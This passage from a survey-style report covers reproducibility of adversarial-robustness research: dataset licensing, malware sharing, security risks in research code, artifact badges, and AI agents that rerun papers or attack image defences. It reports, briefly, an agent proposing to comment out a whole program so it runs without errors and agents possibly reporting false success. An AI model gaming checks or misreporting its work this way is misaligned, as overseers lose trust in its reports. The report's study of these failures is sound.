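A company that sells intrusion detectors might therefore have to skip the botnet data, and its average over the remaining datasets would not be comparable with a university's average over all five. Copyright licences also don't settle privacy questions. CC0 lets anyone copy the loan records, but someone might still be able to recognise a borrower in them.

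Users should take particular care to check the WiDS licence before running TabularBench's library, because it downloads missing datasets automatically. Simonetto and colleagues generated 100 synthetic rows for each real one and released models trained on the data. Synthetic rows and trained models can sometimes reveal details of the original records, so anyone releasing them should find out whether the licence covers them.

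For malware, researchers often publish features instead of files. AMBERC2's *New Open-Access Dataset Released for Adversarial Malware Research* announces a free dataset of 3,799 Windows programs, each described by 2,713 yes/no features based on the functions it imports. The team anonymised the file names. Feature-space scores are easy to compare because everyone can train and attack on the same rows. But researchers can't use the features alone to test whether an altered program works, or to compare a detector that uses other inputs.

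Another option is to release disarmed malware. In 2020 the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs included about ten million malicious Windows programs in the SOREL-20M dataset, after changing two header values so that the files would not run. Researchers can extract new features from these files but cannot test how an altered version behaves without restoring the headers. A skilled user can restore them, so disarming mainly prevents accidents.

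Researchers can publish file hashes instead of distributing the files. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) draws on a collection of more than 450 gigabytes, which is too large for the usual archives, and the apps are under copyright. The paper provides the hash, malware family and source of every app, plus a small sample with ready-made features. Anyone with access to AndroZoo can use the hashes to rebuild the collection, as long as AndroZoo still holds the apps.

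AndroZoo holds 27.4 million apps and controls access with personal keys. Under its *Access Conditions*, applicants must write from an institutional address, and someone in a permanent position must agree to the rules, which forbid commercial use and redistribution without consent. A key expires after six months and covers up to 500,000 apps, more than twice the size of the largest dataset that Chow and colleagues built. With hashes and a key, academics can make close comparisons on real files, but independent researchers and antivirus companies may be unable to take part.

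Access also depends on someone continuing to provide it. In 2012, Xuxian Jiang of North Carolina State University announced the Android Malware Genome Project, which had collected more than 1,200 malicious apps. NC State (2012) reported Jiang's argument that a lack of timely access to samples was holding back defences. According to Wei, Li and colleagues, the collection became the only well-labelled and widely studied dataset that researchers could easily get. By December 2015, its creators had stopped sharing it because they lacked resources. New researchers could then no longer count on getting the apps used to produce years of published scores.

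### Risks to whoever runs the package

A package can also endanger the people who use it. In *On the Security of Research Artifacts*, Rani and Rossow (2026) scanned 509 artifacts from two leading 2025 security conferences, using one scanner to find risky code and another to find software libraries with known vulnerabilities. The two scanners produced 325,338 warnings of 1,744 kinds.

Rani and Rossow took the 50 most widespread kinds, each found in at least 30 artifacts, and examined five random examples of each by hand.

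| Judgement | Warnings | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 146 | 58.4 |
| Unsafe practice with little impact in its current use | 50 | 20.0 |
| Could become exploitable, depending on how people use the code | 34 | 13.6 |
| Deliberate and acceptable in research | 20 | 8.0 |

The researchers summarise the last three rows as showing that 41.6% of the prevalent findings may pose security concerns in practical use. This is a share of 250 sampled warnings, not of artifacts, and only a third of those concerns involve code that could become exploitable. The figure also does not estimate the share among all 325,338 warnings, because the researchers examined the same number of warnings of each kind.

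One of the more serious cases was a script that identifies the software running on a server. The script inserts the server's address into a system command without checking the address, so a malicious address could make the user's computer run other commands.

The most common type of warning, found in 242 artifacts, was for unsafe deserialization, which means turning a saved file back into program objects without checking it. This matters for anyone sharing defended models because pickle, a common Python format for saving them, can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Authors can avoid this by using a format that stores only the model's numbers.

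Rani and Rossow assumed that an attacker controls the inputs to a package but not its code, so their study does not cover packages that contain live malware. Users should run such packages on a machine with no personal files and no connection to other computers.

Reviewing warnings by hand takes time, so the researchers built SAFE, a tool that uses a language model to read the surrounding code. It separated false alarms from security concerns with 84.8% accuracy, at about 13 cents per artifact. In a revised version of the paper, the best result is 94.4%, with Claude Sonnet 5. The first version of SAFE recognised none of the 20 cases where the hazard was deliberate, and attack packages are likely to contain many of those. Authors can help by stating in their instructions which hazards are deliberate, which inputs the code trusts, and whether it is safe to use outside an experiment.

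### Keeping a package usable

Most robustness tools eventually stop receiving updates. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools on GitHub in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. In January 2026, only five had received a change to their main code in the previous 180 days, while 22 were inactive and one was archived. The researchers estimate that the median tool goes inactive after about 41 months and that 30% are still active after five years. Popularity does not guarantee maintenance. CleverHans, a well-known attack library, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 GitHub stars.

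A package that supports one published result should not keep changing, and an inactive tool may still work. But a benchmark that accepts new defences needs updates because machine-learning libraries change and researchers find better attacks. It needs both a permanent copy of each numbered version and a current version that someone maintains. For permanent copies of artifacts, USENIX recommends archives such as Zenodo and does not accept GitHub.

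Researchers should state which version of the benchmark produced each score they publish. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the repository, the exact release or code revision, its maintenance status, the date of data collection, and the supported versions of other software. For TabularBench's loan data, such a record might have shown whether a given score came from the table with 28 features or the one with 47. When a correction changes the scores, organisers should rerun the old entries before ranking them against new ones.

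Authors can also save the exact library versions in a container, a file that recreates the software setup on another machine. This makes reruns easier but preserves any security holes in the old libraries, so users should run old containers offline. A container cannot include a physical phone, so for the Android tests authors need to record the phone's model and operating system separately and keep a few altered apps that are known to work on that phone.

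Someone has to do this work after the students who wrote the code have left. A package should name a maintainer, preferably in a permanent position, and a successor or a date when support will end. In *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that checking artifacts at publication has made them better and more available but has not yet increased reuse. They propose "living artifacts", which run on public research infrastructure and which other teams can extend in new versions. Academic incentives may not help, since USENIX has stopped accepting replication submissions for its 2027 security conference.

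Maintainers also need a rule for retiring datasets that no longer separate defences, such as TabularBench's malware data. They should first run a longer search and an attack suited to the dataset's features, in case a weak attack is hiding the differences. If the best undefended and defended models still differ by no more than chance would explain, maintainers should remove the dataset from the overall ranking. Agreeing on the rule in advance would stop them from dropping a dataset because their own defence does badly on it. They should keep the retired data in the archive, with the date and reason for retirement, so that others can rerun the studies that used it.

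## Getting someone else's package to run

A rerun can fail because a link is dead, a software library has changed or the published number was wrong. Only the last is evidence against the study. To tell these causes apart, a researcher should work through the package in a fixed order and record the outcome of each stage before starting the next.

| Stage | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
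| Obtain the files | Download the code, data, constraints and models | The exact version, the date, anything missing |
| Rebuild the environment | Install the library versions that the authors list, or use their container | The hardware, operating system and versions actually installed |
| Run unchanged | Follow the instructions to the letter | The output, or the first error message |
| Repair only the environment | Install missing libraries, correct file paths | Every change and the time it took |
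| Compare with the paper | Set each result beside the published one | The difference, and the tolerance chosen beforehand |

A repair to the environment changes where the code runs without changing what it calculates, as when someone replaces the original folder names with their own. Changing the perturbation budget, deleting rows that cause an error or rewriting a constraint goes beyond such a repair, because each can change the score. Sometimes the code itself has to change, as with the Android attack that Scano and colleagues corrected twice. Anyone reporting the result should then state that it comes from a modified package. Newer library versions are a borderline case, because an update can change a default setting without causing an error.

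Comparing intermediate results before the final score helps locate the cause of a mismatch. Suppose someone reruns TabularBench's attack on the adversarially trained TabTransformer for phishing URLs and gets a robust accuracy of 49% instead of the published 56.7%. They should first check that the number of test rows matches, then compare the accuracy before the attack. With the released model and data, that accuracy should match almost exactly, so a difference suggests the wrong rows or a model that loaded incorrectly. Next, they should check that every unaltered row satisfies the constraints. If all these checks pass, the cause is probably in the attack, such as a different number of search generations.

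### How often each stage fails

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The team found code for 298 of them (40%). They spent at most an hour getting each package to work, allowed at most ten hours for training a model, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. When a second reviewer found a workaround, the team kept the better outcome.

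| Outcome | Packages | Share of the 298 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 166 | 56 |
| Ran, but lacked parameters, files or outputs | 66 | 22 |
| Ran and gave different results | 11 | 4 |
| Ran and gave the published results | 59 | 20 |

These counts sum the study's figures for each conference. They add up to 302 because each conference's breakdown contains one package too many. The study's text gives 18% for the second row and both 42% and 44% for the share that ran. Later papers have quoted 44% and 46%. The share that matched is 20% either way, or about 8% of all 744 papers.

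Very few packages ran to completion and contradicted the paper. Most failed earlier, so the study provides little evidence that the published results were wrong. The time limit also affects the numbers, because someone who wants to build on a particular defence might spend a week on it and succeed where the reviewers stopped after an hour.

Outdated or unspecified libraries were the most common obstacle. Some packages from as late as 2022 needed version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, which the standard installer no longer supplied. Others called functions from missing files. One package held more than 70 files and no instructions, and its main program was commented out, so none of it would run. Another program was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain but printed only "DONE!".

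Only 17% of packages included a trained model, and only 22% fixed which rows were for training and which for testing. These omissions matter especially for robustness because a user without both items has to train a new model on a different split and attack that one. If the robust accuracy then differs from the paper's, the cause may be the new model rather than a mistake in the paper. The paper's text often can't replace the package, since 267 of the 744 papers did not describe their models' settings at all.

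The 5% tolerance would need adjusting for robustness scores. If it is relative to the published figure, a defence with a published robust accuracy of 56.7% could score anywhere from 53.9% to 59.5% and still count as reproduced, a range wide enough to change the ranking of defences with similar scores. For an undefended model at 8.9%, the permitted difference is less than half a percentage point, and an attack that searches at random might miss by that much by chance. It would be better to repeat the attack with several seeds and compare the spread of results with the reported spread.

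A 2025 follow-up by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, covered all kinds of security research. They collected 2,009 papers from four applied conferences between 2013 and 2023 and found artifacts for 579 (29%). Of the artifacts they tested, 35% ran, 51% did not, 11% needed special hardware or a licence, and 3% took more than ten hours.

Only 78 papers (3.9%) had an artifact that ran and was meant to produce the paper's results. The abstract calls these artifacts reproducible, but the study does not report how many matched the published figures. Many of the other artifacts were tools or demonstrations, which can be useful without reproducing any table in the paper.

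The share of papers at these conferences that had code rose from 3% in 2013 to half in 2023. The share of papers with code that ran rose from about 1% to 21%, though part of that increase may be because the 2023 packages had had less time to break.

About 47% of packages with complete instructions ran, compared with 20% of those with an empty instruction file. Careful authors probably write both better instructions and better code, so adding instructions to a poor package might help less than these figures suggest. One artifact switched off a protection against memory attacks on the user's computer and left it off, with no warning in its instructions, which is another reason to rerun packages on a separate machine.

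### What badges certify

Many conferences now have artifact evaluation committees, whose members try out packages and award badges. Authors usually take part voluntarily, after the conference has accepted their paper. Olszewski (2024) dates the first such efforts in security to 2017, at ACSAC and WiSec. USENIX Security followed in 2020.

To earn the "Available" badge at IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, authors must put the artifact in permanent public storage with a permanent identifier (*Badges*). For the "Functional" badge, under secartifacts' definitions, evaluators judge whether the artifact is documented, contains the key components described in the paper, and runs. For "Results Reproduced", evaluators must obtain the paper's main results with the artifact.

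The 2025 follow-up shows how artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec fared when Olszewski and colleagues tried them later.

| Badge | Artifacts | Ran later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None; authors did not apply | – | 15 |
| Available | 20 | 20 |
| Functional | 140 | 52 |
| Results Reproduced | 22 | 67 |

Artifacts with better badges were more likely to run, but about a quarter of the "Results Reproduced" artifacts did not run, and 10% needed hardware or software that the team lacked. Authors who expect their package to pass are more likely to apply, so the table does not show how much the evaluation improved the packages.

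Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, looked only at packages with this top badge, taking 97 from 2020 and a recent year of ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS. They allowed about an hour for each package, used web searches and AI tools to fix problems, and did not contact the authors. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports how many packages were left after each stage.

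| Condition | Packages left |
|---|---|
| Held the badge | 97 |
| Could still be found, with all key components | 85 |
| Needed only commonly available hardware and software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Needed less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

Evaluators had run every one of these packages near the time of publication, so poor original coding cannot be the main reason packages later failed. Links had died and libraries had changed. Three packages that worked during evaluation were unusable only four months later. Someone with the right equipment might easily run the 23 packages that needed unusual resources. The team did not check whether the 43 working packages still gave the published results.

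A badge records what a committee managed to do at one time, sometimes with access that the public lacks. In a 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 artifacts that USENIX had evaluated in 2022 and agreed with the badges of 15. Most disagreements came from library problems or from data that only the committee could open.

Badges also don't certify that the code is correct, because evaluators who run a package with a backwards hostname rule or a weak attack will still get the paper's numbers. A missing badge is not evidence of a bad package, since authors may not have applied for it. The 2025 team reproduced all the claims of one paper whose artifact had only been judged functional.

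It is less clear whether committees improve matters overall. In the 2023 study, the difference in code release before and after 2020 was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), but this was a weak test because USENIX was the only one of the four conferences with a committee in those years. The 2025 follow-up compared artifacts submitted for evaluation with those that weren't. At ACSAC, submitted artifacts were somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run. At WiSec, they were somewhere between 18 points less likely and 27 points more likely to run.

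Olszewski and colleagues suggest that ACSAC does better because its evaluators spend a month exchanging problems and corrections with authors, while WiSec's evaluators test a fixed submission. This is plausible, since an author can often fix in minutes a problem that would stop someone else, but the evidence is thin. The two conferences' estimated benefits differ by about 26 points, with a margin of error of roughly 33. WiSec also covers wireless security, and 18 of its 64 tested artifacts needed special hardware or a licence, compared with 22 of 216 at ACSAC.

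IEEE S&P's *Evaluation* describes a recent change in which evaluators test code on shared public research computers whenever possible. A later user who can get time on the same computers is much more likely to recreate the environment in which the package worked.

### How 211 image defences became 46

These studies covered security research in general. For adversarial defences specifically, the best figures come from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether AI agents can break published defences, which required a large collection of defences that still run. All of them protect image classifiers, so none is from a constrained domain.

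| Selection step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Preprints from the past ten years | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples, according to a simple text classifier | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about defences, according to a language model | 1,652 |
| Clearly different defences with public code, selected by hand | 211 |
| Ran after a few hours of work | 46 |

Only the last step measures how hard the code is to run. The 46 papers are 22% of the 211, and they yielded 51 implementations because some papers propose several defences and other researchers have reimplemented some of them. Most failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training a model. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not calling the other papers wrong. In many cases they could not assemble a working set of libraries.

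The 22% is lower than the figure in the 2023 security study, where about 44% of packages ran, even though Carlini and colleagues spent longer on each package. They needed a working defended model to attack, which is a stricter requirement than a program that starts. Packages for constrained domains have more parts that can break, because besides the model a user may need the constraint checker, a mathematical solver or, for Android malware, a suitable phone.

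This selection affects any comparison of the defences, because the 46 that remain have recent or well-documented code and may be more or less robust than the 165 that dropped out. A study that reruns older defences should therefore list the ones it could not run and the stage at which each failed.

### Handing the rerun to an AI agent

Much of this work consists of reading an error message, installing something and trying again, which an AI agent with command-line access can also do. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on the packages from the 2023 study. The agent received the paper and the code, issued commands inside a container, and read the output until the program ran or it had no more fixes to try. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

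| | Had run for the human reviewers, following the instructions | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reported a working setup | 23 | 46 |
| Agent did not | 59 | 183 |

The agent set up 28% of the packages that had worked for people. Another 46 setups are hard to classify because the agent may have made repairs beyond the instructions, as the human reviewers also did for some packages, or it may have wrongly reported success. During development, one agent proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would run without errors. A rerun should therefore count as successful only if it produces the expected output, and someone should inspect every change the agent made to the files.

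Heye and colleagues also built a first filter that reads the paper and its instructions to discard packages that clearly would not run. It discarded only six of 130 packages, and three of those six did run. The filter kept almost 95% of the packages that run, a figure they emphasise, but it also kept nearly all of those that don't. The filter and the agent together judged 72% of 126 packages correctly, while always predicting "does not run" would have been right for 74%.

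These results are little evidence about current agents, because Heye and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, both small models from 2024. By August 2026, Hughes had trained an agent called Faraday specifically to replicate papers (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held back from its training. An automated judge scored the agents using a checklist generated for each paper, and Hughes reports that the judge agrees with human assessments.

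Two large efforts in the summer of 2026 tried to rerun papers from that year's ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Neither was limited to robustness. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, an organisation called SAI reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation, 104 of which had public code. It completed 105 reproductions, confirming more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in eight. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, but 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

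Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised the other effort as a public contest. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants and their coding agents produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. It rated 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced, while 23% had at least one claim falsified or contested in a logbook.

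Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A single logbook per paper would have hidden these conflicts, which is a reason to have more than one agent attempt each paper. Abid also cites missing materials and small-scale tests as limitations. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 participants to apply each received $20 in computing credit. Participants could also spend their own money, but $20 is a tiny fraction of SAI's median cost, so many of the tests must have been much smaller than the original experiments.

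In individual logbooks, the word "reproduction" can cover very different kinds of checks. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations marked six of one paper's claims as false after comparing them with the paper's own tables, which took a few seconds and ran no model. For example, the paper reported a 45% drop where its data gave 35%. This check is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't show whether repeating the experiment would give the same data. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a method for dividing a language model's work between a data centre and local devices by asking a different model ten mathematics problems. JIghomena labelled the results as toy-scale and counted no claim as verified.

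The contest's scoring encouraged volume. According to a leaderboard recount posted in reply to ProCreations, the winner submitted 363 logbooks, about 19 a day. The winner's 3,863 points equal the total for 1,770 verified claims, 160 falsified claims and three toy-scale tests if each verified or falsified claim earned two points and each toy-scale test earned one. Under such a rule, many easy claims earn more per hour than one difficult experiment. For a robustness paper, the easy claims would be dataset sizes and accuracy before the attack, while the defence's score under attack would take the most computing to check.

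Agents can also look for problems that rerunning the code would not reveal. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues present AuditOwl, an agent that compares a paper's claims with its code. It examined 100 papers, 87 of which had retrievable code, and reported 609 discrepancies, many of them between what the paper described and what the code did. It found the code behind every traced result in only eight papers.

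Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Those figures measure false alarms but not how many problems AuditOwl missed. A tool like this might detect a hostname rule coded backwards, which evaluators would miss if they only ran the code. It would be less helpful when a constraint is missing from both the paper and the code, because the two would match.

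People who have already tried a package can also help. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the problems that users reported on GitHub for 1,149 recent papers to test whether agents can find what blocks a rerun. A person starting a rerun can read the same reports, which sometimes contain the fix.

### Agents that break defences

Once a defence runs, the next step is an adaptive attack. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of each image defence and asked them to write one. An attack counted as successful if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half of what it had been. The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far with the 51 real implementations:

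| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Turn the code into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function usable for calculating gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Carry out a successful attack with many steps (PGD) | 11 |

The agent broke 21% of the defences, but half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. These defences therefore looked robust for a reason unrelated to their design. On 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, an agent using the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time.

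These scores are from early 2025, several generations of models ago, so they do not measure what current agents can do. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model. If agents can do this reliably, leaderboard organisers could afford an adaptive attack on every entry instead of reserving expert time for the top entries.

For images, a short program can confirm that each altered picture is within the budget and fools the model. Constrained domains would need a stricter check on the agents' work, because an agent that searches only for a lower score could produce invalid examples that the benchmark has no rule against. The organisers should therefore run the validity and functionality tests themselves, on a copy of the code that the agent cannot edit.

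## Reusing a package to test a claim about defences

Once borrowed code runs, researchers can use it to answer new questions. In a 2022 study that appeared at IEEE S&P in 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues did this to ask whether training a model on easily generated, unrealistic adversarial examples protects it against realistic ones. If it does, a developer can harden a model without writing down constraints or rebuilding thousands of malware files.

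### Three domains and seven attacks

The study needed domains with constrained inputs, public data and a realistic attack with available code, and few qualified. The group listed ten earlier attacks that handle constraints in feature space, and only three had public code. The group chose text, botnet traffic and Windows malware, and took most of the material for each from earlier work.

| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
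|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Film reviews, tweets, news | Three botnet families: Neris, Rbot and Virut | One collection of programs |
| Model | DistilBERT, a small language model | Neural network | Random forest |
| Cheap attacks | DeepWordBug (misspells words) | PGD | PGD and MOEVA |
| Realistic attacks | TextFooler and PWWS (swap in synonyms) | FENCE | AIMED (edits the program file) |
| Seconds per cheap example | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.002 and 36 |
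| Seconds per realistic example | 0.70 and 0.57 | 0.95 | 45.3 |
| Hardening | One ordinary pass through the training data, then four on altered sentences | Ten passes of adversarial training | Retraining with altered versions of 1,500 malicious programs |

The group first checked that the examples that took little compute to generate were unrealistic. Correcting the spelling removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. None of PGD's botnet rows satisfied the written constraints, while all of FENCE's did. For malware, the constraints were satisfied by 0% of examples from PGD, 2% from MOEVA with its constraints switched off, and 100% from both ordinary MOEVA and AIMED. AIMED scored 100% partly because the group had derived some of the constraints from files that AIMED had altered. The group still classed MOEVA's examples as unrealistic because MOEVA produces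 a table row without a corresponding program.

### How FENCE keeps its rows consistent

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, designed their attack for models whose features summarise raw data. In the botnet case, the attacker can insert network connections, and the features are totals, minimums, maximums and averages over connections. Changing one feature usually forces others to change, so Chernikova and Oprea group such features into families and pick one representative for each. The attack then repeats these steps:

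1. Find the changeable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If it belongs to a family, change the representative in the direction that helps the attack, then recalculate the rest of the family.
3. If the row is now too far from the original, halve the change and try again.

Suppose a row describes 10 connections with a total of 2,000 bytes and an average of 200. If the gradient points towards adding 1,000 bytes, FENCE raises the total to 3,000 and sets the average to 300. If that exceeds the perturbation budget, it tries 2,500 and 250. PGD would change the total and the average separately, so the average would almost certainly no longer equal the total divided by 10.

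FENCE also needs a final step that turns the altered row back into raw data. Anyone adapting it to a new domain must define the families, the update rules and this final step. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this work as rewriting most of the components, though for botnets they could reuse the original code.

### Three different answers

The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attacks, in per cent. For text it uses PWWS, which played no part in the training.

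| Data | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 (PGD), 75.8 (MOEVA) | 95.2 |

Misspelled text gave between about a third and just over half of the benefit of realistic text. For botnets, the unrealistic examples worked as well as the realistic ones. For malware, they gave almost no benefit. The undefended model had recognised 1,069 malicious test programs, so PGD's gain of 0.6 percentage points amounts to about six programs, compared with about 200 for AIMED.

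Generating four times as many unrealistic examples, which take little compute to produce, did not help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, generating more will never help. This conclusion goes well beyond what a fourfold increase in two domains can show.

The perfect botnet scores also need some caution. The paper's text gives gains of 96 and 95.3 points and a final robust accuracy of 99.7%, none of which matches its table. The Rbot detector's initial AUC was only 0.635, when guessing would give 0.5. As in TabularBench, robust accuracy counts only the botnet examples, so a detector that flagged all traffic would score 100%. A false-alarm rate would reveal this, but not the AUC that the paper reports for the hardened detectors.

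### Why the answers differed

To explain the results, the group compared where each attack moves its examples. Cosine similarity measures whether two attacks push an example in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same and 0 meaning at right angles. The group also defined a measure called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Aggressiveness is the distance from the original example to the altered one, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. If an attack moves a botnet row by 2 units and the nearest correctly classified row of normal traffic is 10 units away, its aggressiveness is 0.2.

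The group measured these distances in the model's last hidden layer for text, where each sentence becomes a list of numbers, and in the feature table for botnets and malware. Only the text results therefore involve a model's internal representations.

| Data | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection from cheap examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
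| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Botnet: Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Botnet: Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

Malware differs clearly from the other two domains because AIMED moved programs much further than PGD did, and in a different direction. Distance and direction do not explain why protection was partial for text and full for botnets. On Neris, PGD moved rows only a quarter as far as FENCE did, yet training on the PGD rows gave full protection. On the film reviews, the two attacks matched more closely, but training on the one that needs less computation worked less well.

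The features that each attack changed are more informative. On Neris, both PGD and FENCE made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. Training on PGD's rows could therefore fix the weakness that FENCE exploits. On malware, MOEVA changed almost nothing except how often each byte value occurs in the file. AIMED also changed many of the features that record imported functions. Across the whole table, AIMED changed 266 features in every example.

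For text, the group argues that TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's and so cover more of the model's weak spots. For altered positive film reviews, TextFooler's spread score was 72% higher. But the score sums distances without averaging them, so an attack with more examples can score higher even if its examples are no more spread out.

The three domains also differ in model type and hardening method, so the study cannot show that the attacks alone caused the different results. In the malware case, the group limited MOEVA to a budget of 0.1, far less than the distance AIMED covers. MOEVA's examples may have failed because they were unrealistic or because they were too close to the originals. Someone with the package could investigate by retraining the forest on MOEVA examples made with a much larger budget.

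### What travels with borrowed data

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggested that others use their released data, attacks and models as a benchmark, especially those for malware, which took considerable engineering and computing to produce.

Several groups have used parts of this material, each to check something different. The malware collection came from a 2020 study by Aghakhani and colleagues on whether classifiers can handle packed programs. It later became the Malware dataset in TabularBench, which also includes FENCE's botnet features. Nishad and colleagues later used the LCLD loan data to test their 2025 attack.

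| Borrower | Borrowed material | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | FENCE's code and botnet features | Whether altered rows satisfy written constraints | Missing rules; traffic that does not work |
| Simonetto and colleagues | Botnet and malware tables | Whether original rows satisfy the constraints | Missing rules; wrong labels |
| Nishad and colleagues | Loan table | Whether each altered row obeys the constraints before counting as a success | Errors in the constraints themselves |

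None of these checks would catch a rule that forbids something a real attacker could do. Chernikova and Oprea assumed an attacker who inserts connections, and TabularBench contains a matching rule that the number of connections must not fall. But someone who controls a botnet can also tell its machines to connect less often, though that may make the botnet less useful. A defence could therefore do well on the benchmark and still miss a botnet that reduces its connections.

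Decisions about what an attacker can change may also differ between papers without anyone pointing it out. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 141 unmodifiable features in the malware data. The same research group elsewhere gives 88 for a table with the same 24,222 columns. The difference of 53 features is a tiny share of the table, but it could matter if a model relies on one of them.

Even the format of a table can restrict an attack. Nishad and colleagues look for one change that works on every input. The loan data stores a loan's purpose in separate yes/no columns. Subtracting 1 from the "car" column and adding 1 to the "wedding" column turns a car loan into a valid wedding loan, but it leaves a house loan with −1 in one column and two purposes marked. No single change to these columns works for every loan, so a universal attack that satisfies the constraints must leave the purpose unchanged,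 even though a real applicant could state a different one.

### Eight borrowed defences under a new attack

In May 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi retested eight Android malware detectors. One of them, PAD-SMA, had been considered robust but was vulnerable to their new attack. They reused the Malscan dataset of 23,196 apps, DREBIN's method of extracting features, and detector designs from earlier papers. They mainly changed the attacks, running gradient attacks for 10,000 iterations, tuning each attack to each defence, and improving the rounding of fractions to 0 or 1.

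The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for five of the eight defences. ICNN and PAD-SMA have a second model to detect tampering, and an app flagged by that model counts as malware in these results.

| Defence | Harmless apps flagged | Up to 10 features changed | Up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 3.1 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
| ICNN (tampering detector only) | 10.6 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
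| AT-rFGSM (adversarial training) | 6.5 | 51.4 | 92.0 | 99.5 |
| AT-MaxMA (adversarial training with several attacks) | 9.6 | 23.3 | 65.2 | 96.6 |
| PAD-SMA (both) | 10.4 | 36.3 | 89.8 | 94.6 |

AT-MaxMA is clearly better than PAD-SMA when the attacker can change up to 50 features, and it flags slightly fewer harmless apps. PAD-SMA is slightly better only when there is no limit on how many features the attacker can change.

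The attacks received careful tuning, but it is less clear whether the defences did. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi do not give the training settings for the eight detectors or report reproducing a published robustness score. Better attacks probably explain much of the drop in PAD-SMA's measured robustness, but a weaker copy of PAD-SMA could explain some of it. Reassuringly, the copy's tampering detector worked. When the attack ignored that detector, it succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

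The description of the data also doesn't match the size of the test set. A random fifth of Malscan's 11,583 malicious apps would be about 2,300, but the study attacks 3,104. The published error rates fit the larger number, so the dataset or the split must differ from the description. Anyone comparing a new defence with these scores would need the actual list of apps.

### A detector that added code cannot fool

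Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reused existing material on a larger scale in *More Is Never Less*, published in November. They took their apps from an extended release of Chow and colleagues' Hypercube dataset, which contains 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. They compared their own detector, MalSets, with 12 earlier ones. For the attacks, they used 33,280 code fragments collected from harmless apps for earlier work, along with a record of the features each fragment adds.

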